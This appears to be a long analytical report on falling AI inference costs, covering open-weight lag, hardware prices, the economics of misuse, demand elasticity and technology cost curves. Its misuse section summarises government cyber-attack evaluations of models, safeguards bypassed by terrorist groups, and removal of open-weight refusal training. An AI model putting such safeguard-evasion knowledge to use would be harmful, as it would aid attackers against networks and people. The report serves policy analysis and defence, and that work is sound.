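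A mixture-of-experts model can run much faster at home than a dense model of similar size. Qwen3 30B-A3B needs nearly as much memory, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its maximum speed is roughly ten times higher. A single user gets this benefit in full, unlike a provider serving large batches. The July 2025 version scored 71% on GPQA Diamond.

### What could lengthen the lags

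The best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The parameters alone would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. Home users therefore have to wait for a small model that does the same work.

If models of a fixed size keep improving at recalling obscure facts as slowly as Li estimated, one the size of Qwen3 32B would need about 20 years to match one the size of Kimi K3, or about eight years at the fastest rate in Li's interval. A web search can supply many of the missing facts much sooner.

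The lag between a frontier model and an open-weight model that matches it depends on the starting date. If a laboratory finishes a model in January, gives it to selected partners in April and sells it to everyone in July, and an open-weight model matches it in September, the lag is eight, five or two months. Raschka starts from public availability and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Withholding a model can therefore make the lag measured from public release look shorter, even though ordinary buyers wait longer.

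Developers limited access to several models in 2026. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to the announcement Willison quotes. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that an open-weight model was similarly skilled at building cyberattacks. They work at Anthropic, but their timing is close to Epoch AI's estimate. Limited access may still slow rivals down by making a model harder to distil.

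**Private data and tools.** Closed laboratories can train on feedback from their own users, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies this as a technical area they could dominate. Tools can matter as much as the model, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who downloads an equally capable model would still have to build or find equivalent tools.

New closed models can also reopen a gap quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro reached Moonshot's API in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index, by three points. By December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Revisions to the index may explain some of that change.

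Demand from data centres made memory chips scarce in 2026 and raised the price of consumer devices. Graphics cards also became more expensive. Epoch AI put the RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025. The AI Bench prices a used RTX 4090 at $1,800, which it says is 50 to 60% of the cost of an RTX 5090. That implies a price of $3,000 to $3,600 for the RTX 5090. The memory shortage is probably only one reason for the increase, since the RTX 5090 was already in short supply.

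Higher hardware prices probably affect how many people can run a model at home more than they affect when this first becomes possible. Epoch AI's limit on model size for a single card rose from 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 to 40 billion on the RTX 5090. If the parameters needed for a given score halve every 3.5 months, as the densing law estimates, a new 28-billion-parameter model would match the score of an older 40-billion-parameter model in less than two months. By the same estimate, a buyer with half as much usable memory waits about 3.5 months longer for a given benchmark score.

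## Cheap capability and misuse

As the price of a given capability falls, more people can afford it, including those who want to misuse it. According to the argument that this makes AI more dangerous, a harmful capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, first appears in a few expensive models whose developers monitor how customers use them. Its price then falls, and within months someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability. The developer of that model can't see what people do with their own copies.

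Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where government institutes regularly test new models. The tests show that capabilities spread and get cheaper, but not that price had been holding attackers back.

### When money is the barrier

Tokens are only part of the cost of an attack, which may also require skilled labour and equipment and carries a risk of punishment. If inference makes up a share *s* of the total cost and its price falls by a factor of *k*, the attack costs 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* times as much as before.

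The table uses invented figures for three kinds of misuse, per $10,000 of total cost. The punishment column shows how much the attacker would pay to avoid the risk of being caught.

| Kind of misuse | Inference | Labour | Equipment | Punishment | Total if inference becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by mass messaging | $8,000 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 | $2,800 |
| Breaking into one company | $500 | $6,000 | $500 | $3,000 | $9,550 |
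| An attack that needs a laboratory | $100 | $4,000 | $4,900 | $1,000 | $9,910 |

Cheaper tokens matter most for misuse that repeats a simple job many times. They hardly change the cost of the other two kinds, but a more capable model can reduce it a lot by doing work that used to require an expert. If an agent replaced $5,000 of the labour in the second row for an extra $500 of inference, the total would fall from $10,000 to $5,500, and the risk of punishment would become the largest cost.

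*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could supply the missing skill. The research organisation RAND ran the randomised trial for AISI, giving 157 people cybersecurity challenges that made up three complete attacks. Half the participants could use AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. But the effects on completing an attack were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

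Skill was therefore still a barrier, although a trial this small could miss a moderate effect. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Later models can carry out much longer attacks on their own, so the results probably understate what a novice could do by the end of that year.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how the same technical progress spreads old capabilities and creates new ones. They write a model's performance *p* as

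*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here, *i* is the money spent on computation, *f*ₕ converts that money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement has an access effect, which lowers the cost of a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can buy.

Suppose that spending ten times as much adds 10 points to a model's score, that efficiency improves tenfold a year, and that a dangerous capability appears at 90 points. The table shows the best score each budget can buy.

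| Year | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 130 | 110 | 90 |

The best-funded developer reaches the capability in year 1, and the smallest developer reaches it in year 5. By then the leader has reached 130 points and could use its stronger model to defend against the weaker models. In practice, leaders also increase their budgets, which widens the gap.

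Larger developers' lead in performance is less useful if extra performance stops mattering above some level, because smaller developers can then catch up. Some capabilities may also favour attackers so strongly that a better model can't provide a defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

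The paper mainly covers the cost of training, but both effects also apply to inference. With prices falling 13-fold a year, as Emberson and Roodman estimated, someone with a thousandth of the leader's budget per task would get the same capability about 2.7 years later.

Once a finished model is available, the cost of training no longer limits who can use its capabilities. The developer with $10,000 in the table doesn't have to wait until year 5 if somebody else sells access or publishes the weights in year 2. Pilz and colleagues discuss both routes, as well as theft. Spending more on inference also lets a rich defender run many more copies of the same model than a poor attacker can.

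### Hosted access and downloadable weights

A provider that sells access through an API can refuse requests, monitor use and ban customers. It can also improve its safeguards after release or withdraw the model. Lower prices leave these controls in place, though more customers may mean more use to monitor. The controls sometimes fail. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions research on terrorist groups that bypassed the safeguards of commercial chatbots.

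Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these controls permanently, as AISI points out. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but users can often undo that training easily.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that even the unmodified open-weight model refused requests inconsistently. It refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. That test measured how willingly and in how much detail the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

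Companies that host open-weight models can monitor customers too, but someone they ban can switch to another host, or rent chips and run the model privately. The largest models, such as Kimi K3, are far too big for a home computer, so most attackers would have to use a host or a cloud company.

### Cost and success in official cyber tests

AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is growth of almost sixfold a year under the same token limit. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the trend.

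However, the cost of a fixed number of tokens varies by model. Bowley notes in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Mythos cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI also has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Money was not the main obstacle in this test. Of the cheaper models, GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

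*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. At five times Opus's price, a full run would cost about $425, or roughly $710 per success. The first model to complete the attack fairly reliably was therefore already much cheaper than a human expert, and Anthropic's restrictions on access kept it from most people more than its price did.

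Kimi K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It was further behind at developing exploits, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in about 20.

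UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way through. According to AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on newer networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. The gap between open and closed models had stayed about the same, but open models had become much more capable.

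### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had noticed this skill improving with further training and traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

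*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. They doubled the number of failures, but for an attacker who can try again on another target, the cost per success would rise by only about 12%, which a modest fall in price would offset. The cuts matter more if they make some targets impossible for the model to attack successfully, which the overall score doesn't show. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

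Moonshot argues that its release should not advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. It also says that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that outsiders can't check a comparison based on an internal test. Moonshot reports that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on this test, slightly better than K3.1 Pro, so attackers could also choose that model.

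### What defenders gain

Defenders can buy the same cheap capability. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to find several real configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, which they then fixed. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

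Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer. Cheap models help both attackers and defenders find a flaw, but the defender still has to repair it on every affected machine.

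Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe, as Epoch AI reports. This is some evidence that a developer can sell such a model safely through an API. It is much weaker evidence that releasing the weights would be safe, because OpenAI kept safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5.

Large-scale misuse also remains expensive. At $46 a run with GLM-5.2, attacking 10,000 networks once each would cost $460,000, and most of the attempts might fail. An organised criminal group might be able to pay this, but few individuals could. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the same campaign would then cost about $35,000.

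### Policy responses

Developers can release a model in stages and give defenders access first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, alongside a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, defenders can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent. But the developer decides who gets early access, and small organisations may get neither the model nor the staff to act on its findings. The delay also gives little protection to systems whose owners take more than a few months to install repairs.

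Safeguards built into a model's weights need no monitoring. Removing dangerous training data may also work for longer than teaching a model to refuse, since there is less skill left to unlock. The Kimi case shows that a developer can remove such data and still release a strong programming model, but it also shows how much skill can survive. Removing the data also makes the model less useful to defenders. If another developer publishes an equally capable model without removing the data, attackers can use that instead.

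Papadatos recommends a stricter option, which is not to publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. This avoids an irreversible decision, but it would deprive users of private hosting and stable models that no provider can withdraw, and make some safety research harder. It works only if every leading developer cooperates, including those in other countries. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open-weight models.

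Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their large customers are and shut down models that are causing harm. These measures could reach people who run open weights on rented chips. They become less effective as the same capability fits into smaller models, because an attacker with a suitable graphics card doesn't need a cloud company.

Governments can also make attacks harder, whichever model the attacker uses. In cybersecurity, this means fixing known flaws and improving basic defences. In biology, Pilz and colleagues propose controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who has the knowledge still can't easily get the materials. These measures keep working after a capability has spread, but they are slow to put in place and impose costs on many organisations that had no part in developing the model.

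Even good defences may not be enough against capabilities that strongly favour attackers. Pilz and colleagues think governments may then have to restrict development itself, and that developers might agree to pause. A pause is easiest to arrange while only a few companies can build a model with such capabilities, and that number grows steadily as costs fall.

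## Whether cheaper AI raises total use and spending

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would not reduce Britain's coal use. An engine that needs less coal is cheaper to run, so people use engines for more work, and total coal consumption can rise. In Scottish ironmaking, for example, the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet the industry's total coal consumption rose tenfold. This effect is now known as the Jevons paradox, and Phillips reports that investors have often cited it to dismiss concerns about falling token prices.

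Applied to AI, the argument combines three claims that need not all be true: that a lower price leads people to use more tokens, to spend more on them, and to use more chips and electricity.

### A tenfold price cut

The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is constant, then

tokens used = *A* × price^(−*e*), and spending = *A* × price^(1 − *e*)

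where *A* is the size of the market. Spending rises after a price cut only if *e* is greater than 1. The table shows what each quantity is multiplied by after a tenfold cut.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Spending | Computation, if each token needs a tenth as much | Computation, if only margins shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 32 |

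Use rises in every row of the table, so growing token volumes alone don't establish the Jevons paradox. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) assume in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price equals the provider's cost. Under that assumption, spending and resource use rise or fall together, and both rise only if the elasticity is above 1. But API prices appear to be well above serving costs. If competition cuts those margins, customers can spend less while providers need more chips, as in the last column of the first row.

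### How use grows

Lower prices make new tasks worth doing, such as CatalystNeuro's review of ten thousand papers. Buyers can also use more tokens on existing tasks by letting a model reason for longer or using an agent that calls the model many times. In Zhang and colleagues' theoretical model of the market, software developers choose more reasoning, more tool calls and longer inputs as tokens become cheaper.

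Buyers can also move to better models, which keeps spending up even if they use no more tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid fairly stable average prices during 2025, about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median token came from increasingly capable models, whose score on Artificial Analysis' index rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues found that from February 2024 to October 2026, the average price paid fell 17% a year, while the quality-adjusted price fell 71% a year. Measured in logs, buyers took only about 15% of the quality-adjusted decline as cheaper tokens and most of the rest as better models.

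Most buyers still don't use the best models. In December 2025, 90% of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, when the best available scored above 0.7. How capable a model buyers need also depends on the task. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation and 17 cents for translation.

### Token volumes

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. Developers bought 7 billion tokens a minute through Google's API in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*, and nearly 32 billion a minute a year later, according to Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Zhang and colleagues provide the figures for OpenRouter.

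| | Earlier volume | Later volume | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | 480 trillion a month, May 2025 | 3.2 quadrillion a month, May 2026 | 6.7-fold |
| Google API | 7 billion a minute, third quarter of 2025 | 32 billion a minute, third quarter of 2026 | 4.6-fold |
| OpenRouter | 12 billion a week, February 2024 | 164 trillion a week, October 2026 | 35-fold |

Google's overall total includes features that people use without paying by the token. Its API figure is closer to commercial demand but leaves out Google's own apps. OpenRouter is a small part of the market, and its volume also grows when developers switch to it from buying directly from a provider.

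Token counts can also grow faster than useful work, because agents reread the same text at every step. In the 30-step agent task priced earlier, 93% of the tokens were cached input. Cached tokens take little computation to process, so the token count also overstates the growth in computation.

### Separating price from quality

Models improved while prices fell, so a plot of price against use can't show how much of the growth in use came from lower prices. Suppose the price of a token halves in a year, which by itself would double use, and models also become more reliable, which by itself would quadruple it. Together, the two changes raise use eightfold. An analyst who attributed all the growth to the price cut would calculate an elasticity of ln 8 / ln 2, or 3, when the true figure is 1.

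OpenRouter's growth would imply a similarly high elasticity of almost 3. In logs, token use rose by 3.57 a year while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 1.25. When a better model comes out at the same price, this price measure already counts that as a price cut. But some of the growth came from new customers who would have arrived anyway, and from abilities that no earlier model had offered at any price.

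Comparing different models at a single point in time creates the opposite error, because better models cost more and also attract more users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, plotted price against use and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. Claude Sonnet 4 was used slightly more than Gemini 2.0 Flash despite costing 13 times as much. The study concludes that demand is not very sensitive to price, but the weak relationship could also mean that Claude was better at its customers' tasks.

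Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They estimated an elasticity of 0.55 when they controlled for the date and the hosts' characteristics, and 1.08 when they also controlled for differences between models. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. It compares hosts of the same model on the same day and allows for each host's usual popularity.

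Total demand is less sensitive to price than this, because a host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts. Suppose ten equal hosts sell a model, and one of them cuts its price by 10% and sells 12% more. If five sixths of the extra sales come from its rivals, total use rises by only 0.2%. The average price falls by about 1%, so the model's overall elasticity is about 0.2. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically.

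Demirer and colleagues therefore consider a Jevons paradox unlikely in the short run. They do not rule one out in the long run, because a firm may take months or years to decide how to use a cheaper model. Their estimate is based on day-to-day price changes and would miss that response.

Zhang and colleagues also found that capability strongly affects which models people choose. In their main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share of tokens. To gain that much share through price alone, a developer would have to cut its price about 53-fold. However, that calculation uses their lowest estimate of price sensitivity, 0.69, which is probably too low, because a developer facing such insensitive demand could earn more by raising its price. Their other estimates go up to about 2, and at that level a fourfold cut would be enough. These estimates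 describe how models divide up the market, so they don't directly show how fast the market would grow.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines whether new models took tokens from existing ones. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of rival companies' models did not visibly change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released that month, grew quickly without an obvious drop in use of any model Fradkin compared it with. This suggests that it attracted new use, although a large application joining OpenRouter at the same time would have produced the same pattern.

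Fradkin's data also show that spending can grow much more slowly than use. Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's daily volume rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens, while its daily revenue rose from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Revenue per million tokens roughly halved, from $1.70 to about 80 cents. Price cuts can't explain this, because Fradkin valued all the tokens at April 2025 prices. Customers must have shifted towards cheaper models or cheaper kinds of token.

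### Spending in 2026

Company accounts show that spending is still growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, although quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. But one company's revenue can rise at its rivals' expense. OpenAI's finance chief said its revenue from business customers grew 32% between June and July 2026, and Roytburg notes that this growth seemed to come from larger market share.

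Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the year to the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That total includes ordinary cloud services. Google also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic, so adding the two companies' revenues would count some of the money twice.

Surveys and outside estimates cover more of the market but define AI spending differently. In a survey of American firms, the Atlanta Fed (2026) found average AI spending of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected spending of $2,068 in 2026, an increase of 52%. It scales this up to about $280 billion for all private firms in the United States. In an interview published by excessreturnspod as *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar put spending on generative AI outside China at $110 billion in the year to June 2026. The Atlanta Fed's figure is higher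 partly because it covers all kinds of AI investment and includes planned spending.

In Ramp's data on business customers, by contrast, token use kept rising in August and September 2026 but spending stayed flat, which Ramp's Ara Kharazian said had never happened before. The 1% of firms that spend the most cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 a month. Roytburg reports that this group provides about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If it accounts for the same share of spending in Ramp's data, and employment didn't change, the other 99% of firms must have spent about 40% more for the total to stay flat.

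In late November, Kharazian told Phillips that the firms using AI the most were still slowing their spending the fastest. Many companies had encouraged heavy use in the spring, and some ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, and other firms began setting cheaper models as the default. The slowdown may therefore be partly a one-time correction of waste.

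Flat spending while prices fall is consistent with an elasticity of 1, but these two months don't provide a reliable estimate. One reason is that some firms lowered the average price themselves by switching to cheaper models, rather than responding to a price cut.

Ramp's data also miss consumers, foreign firms and spending that has moved from OpenAI and Anthropic to other providers. This last gap may be small, since only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp use open-weight or Chinese models.

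The flat months in Ramp's data are also compatible with Anthropic's 47% quarterly growth. Suppose a company's monthly revenue is $3 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion in the second quarter, then stays at $6 billion throughout the third. Its quarterly revenue rises 50%, from $12 billion to $18 billion, even though monthly revenue is flat from July to September. If Anthropic's sales followed a similar path, the slowdown would show up fully only in its fourth-quarter results.

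The trading firm Citadel Securities argues that cheaper tokens need not reduce demand for AI infrastructure, because lower costs can lead to more use. This holds for chips if token use grows faster than the number of tokens each chip can produce.

### Chips and electricity

Anthropic's growth allows a rough estimate of how much more computing capacity its customers needed. SemiAnalysis puts the company's inference revenue per megawatt at about $16 million in 2025 and more than $60 million in 2026. If those are annual figures and all revenue comes from inference, third-quarter sales imply about 350 megawatts in 2025 and at most 1,130 a year later. Capacity would then have roughly tripled while revenue rose 12-fold. Running 1,130 megawatts at full power for a year would take just under 10 terawatt-hours of electricity. On this estimate, Anthropic's resource use rose despite large gains in revenue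 per megawatt, but that doesn't show that lower prices caused the increase.

Investment figures are larger but are weaker evidence about inference. Rijo reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in. Phillips cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest American cloud companies will spend $800 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. These sums include training, buildings and ordinary cloud services. They also reflect expected demand, which may not arrive.

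Electricity use is harder to estimate because companies' totals usually combine inference with other work. Google's API volume grew 4.6-fold in a year, so serving it took more electricity unless the average used per token fell by more than 78%. Better chips, smaller models and more cached input could have cut it that much, but token counts alone can't show whether they did.

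## Earlier technologies and forecasts of future prices

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane falls as manufacturers build more of them. Later researchers applied the idea to many other products and called the result an experience curve:

unit cost = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, *x* is the number of units made so far and *b* sets how fast cost falls. Each doubling of *x* cuts the unit cost by 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20%, *b* is 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20. The 512th costs $13.42 and the 1,024th $10.74, so making those additional 512 units lowers the unit cost by only $2.68.

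Moore's law links progress to time instead. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The general version has the cost of a technology falling by a constant percentage each year:

cost = *C*₀ × *e*^(−*mt*)

The two laws give the same prices if production grows exponentially. If cumulative production rises by *g* a year in logs, putting *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*gt*) into the experience curve gives a cost that falls by *bg* a year, which is Moore's law with *m* = *bg*. Solar panel prices, for example, fell about 10% a year while production doubled roughly every three years, or rose 0.23 a year in logs. That makes *b* about 0.43 and the learning rate about 26%, but a steady 10% annual fall fits the same prices equally well.

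Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. Google's token volume grew 6.7-fold in a year. If the industry's cumulative output grew at the same rate, a 13-fold annual fall in price implies a learning rate of 61%, and the decline in Zhu's hedonic index implies 17%. If cumulative output later doubled only once a year, prices would fall about 2.5-fold a year at the 61% learning rate, but still 13-fold under Moore's law. Neither law establishes whether higher output causes lower prices, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

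### Tests on past prices

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, forecast the later years and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two were hard to tell apart because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. A law that combined time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

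Errors grew with the forecasting horizon. The square root of the error in the log of cost rose by about 0.025 with each additional year, so the error grew at an increasing rate. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, which increased the ratio between the top and bottom of the range from 4 to about 27.

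Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk, in which each year's surprise permanently shifts the price. If an analyst estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the average squared error is

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of the yearly surprises, in logs. The *τ* in the brackets comes from surprises adding up, and *τ*²/*m* comes from misjudging the trend. The table applies the formula to an invented service that costs $100 today. Its price has fallen tenfold a year for five years, and *K* is 0.5.

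| Years ahead | Forecast | Typical error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 2.2-fold | $4.60 to $22 |
| 3 | 10 cents | 4.7-fold | 2 to 47 cents |
| 5 | 0.1 cents | 9.4-fold | 0.01 to 0.9 cents |

These ranges are probably too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond made thousands of forecasts for 53 technologies, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because years of fast or slow improvement tend to follow one another. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Extending that relationship to a tenfold annual price fall would put *K* at about 1.8, although no technology in their sample fell in price nearly that fast. The formula also requires more than three yearly changes, and detailed price data for AI go back only about three years.

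The test covers only technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies because the improvement was not statistically significant. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. The results therefore show how well an established decline in cost persists, but not how likely the cost of a new technology is to decline.

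Switching from a time trend to an experience curve would not have avoided most large forecasting errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 study, found that when one method's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

### Computing, storage, sequencing and solar panels

Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computers improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, then by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. At that rate, the improvement over 61 years is about 400 billion-fold. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* compares several long-run studies and finds a similar pace, about tenfold every five years.

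The rate depends on the measure, though. According to Human Progress, a website that collects data on living standards, hardware able to do a billion calculations a second cost $46.4 million in 1984 and 3 cents in 2017, in 2018 dollars. That is a tenfold fall every 3.6 years.

Progress has since slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new kinds of chip and cloud services, and found that the cost of computation still fell quickly after the mid-2010s, but more slowly than before. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, reports that Moore's law has also slowed, based on transistor counts for ordinary processors up to 2025.

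Hard disk prices fell by 44% a year (0.58 in logs) over the 20 years that Farmer and Lafond studied. That decline has since nearly stopped. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the density of magnetic storage is now growing very slowly.

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell 190,000-fold in two decades, to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. Much of the fall came in a burst. Between January and October 2008 the cost dropped from about $3 million to $750,000. NHGRI, the US genome research institute that collected the data, dates the break in the trend to the month its sequencing centres switched to a new generation of machines. A trend fitted to earlier prices would not have predicted it. The burst didn't last. Farmer and Lafond measured a fall of 0.84 a year in natural logs over 13 years, but the average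 over the full two decades is about 0.61.

A watt of solar capacity cost $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and 82 cents in 2013. The price has fallen about 10% a year since 1980, which implies that it fell about 17% a year before then. It rose for several years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, and then resumed falling. Despite the long decline, Farmer and Lafond estimated in 2015 that there was a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

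### Comparing AI with these technologies

Roodman and Bye write that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing did, six times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity, using electricity prices up to 1973.

These are ratios of logarithmic rates. A 13-fold annual fall in AI prices is a fall of 2.56 in the natural log of the price. Lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, according to TechSpot, which is a fall of 0.14 a year. Dividing 2.56 by 0.14 gives 18, and the same calculation gives the published ratios for computing and sequencing. "Eighteen times as fast" therefore means that AI prices fall by the same factor in one year as battery prices did in 18. A $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years at the AI rate and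 about $37,800 at the battery rate.

| Technology | Fall per year, in logs | AI ratio at 13-fold a year | AI ratio on Zhu's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.61 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Computing | 0.44 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Lithium batteries | 0.14 | 18 | 3.7 |

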